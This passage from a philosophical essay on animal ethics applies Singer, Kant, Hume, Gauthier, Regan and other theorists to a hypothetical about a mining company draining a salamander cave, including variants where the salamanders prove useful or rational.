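Singer would not necessarily tell the company to move the salamanders. He would presumably prefer to spend the $50,000 elsewhere if it could prevent more suffering there. The salamanders would lose out, but not because they are useless. Carruthers would ask what draining the cave shows about the managers. Killing animals to get at limestone is less plainly cruel than Astrid's darts, though managers who never considered the salamanders might seem callous.

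Now suppose a chemist discovers that the salamanders' skin contains a valuable antibiotic. The company would probably pay for the move at once, but on most of these views it would owe the salamanders no more than before. Gauthier would say the company was protecting an asset and could stop as soon as someone learned to make the drug in a laboratory. For Singer, the patients who need the drug would be a new reason to keep the salamanders alive, but a reason to kill them if collecting the drug meant killing them. The discovery would make no difference under Regan's or Nussbaum's theory. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel might see the beginning of a relationship. Kant's remarks about the old dog suggest that some service calls for gratitude, but a salamander doesn't serve anyone by having a certain kind of skin.

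So hardly any of these theories supports applying fairness to an animal because it is useful, even though one might expect Hume and Gauthier to defend doing so. Someone who thinks a helpful animal has earned better treatment would need a theory of desert that applies to animals that don't know they are helping.

Finally, suppose the salamanders turn out to be rational. They scratch a message on the cave wall asking the company to stop, but they are still powerless and have nothing to trade. Kant and Carruthers would now say the company owes them justice. Hume would still require only gentle treatment, and Gauthier would require nothing unless someone took up their cause. Anyone who thinks the message gives the salamanders a right to stay must believe that justice can protect beings with nothing to trade.
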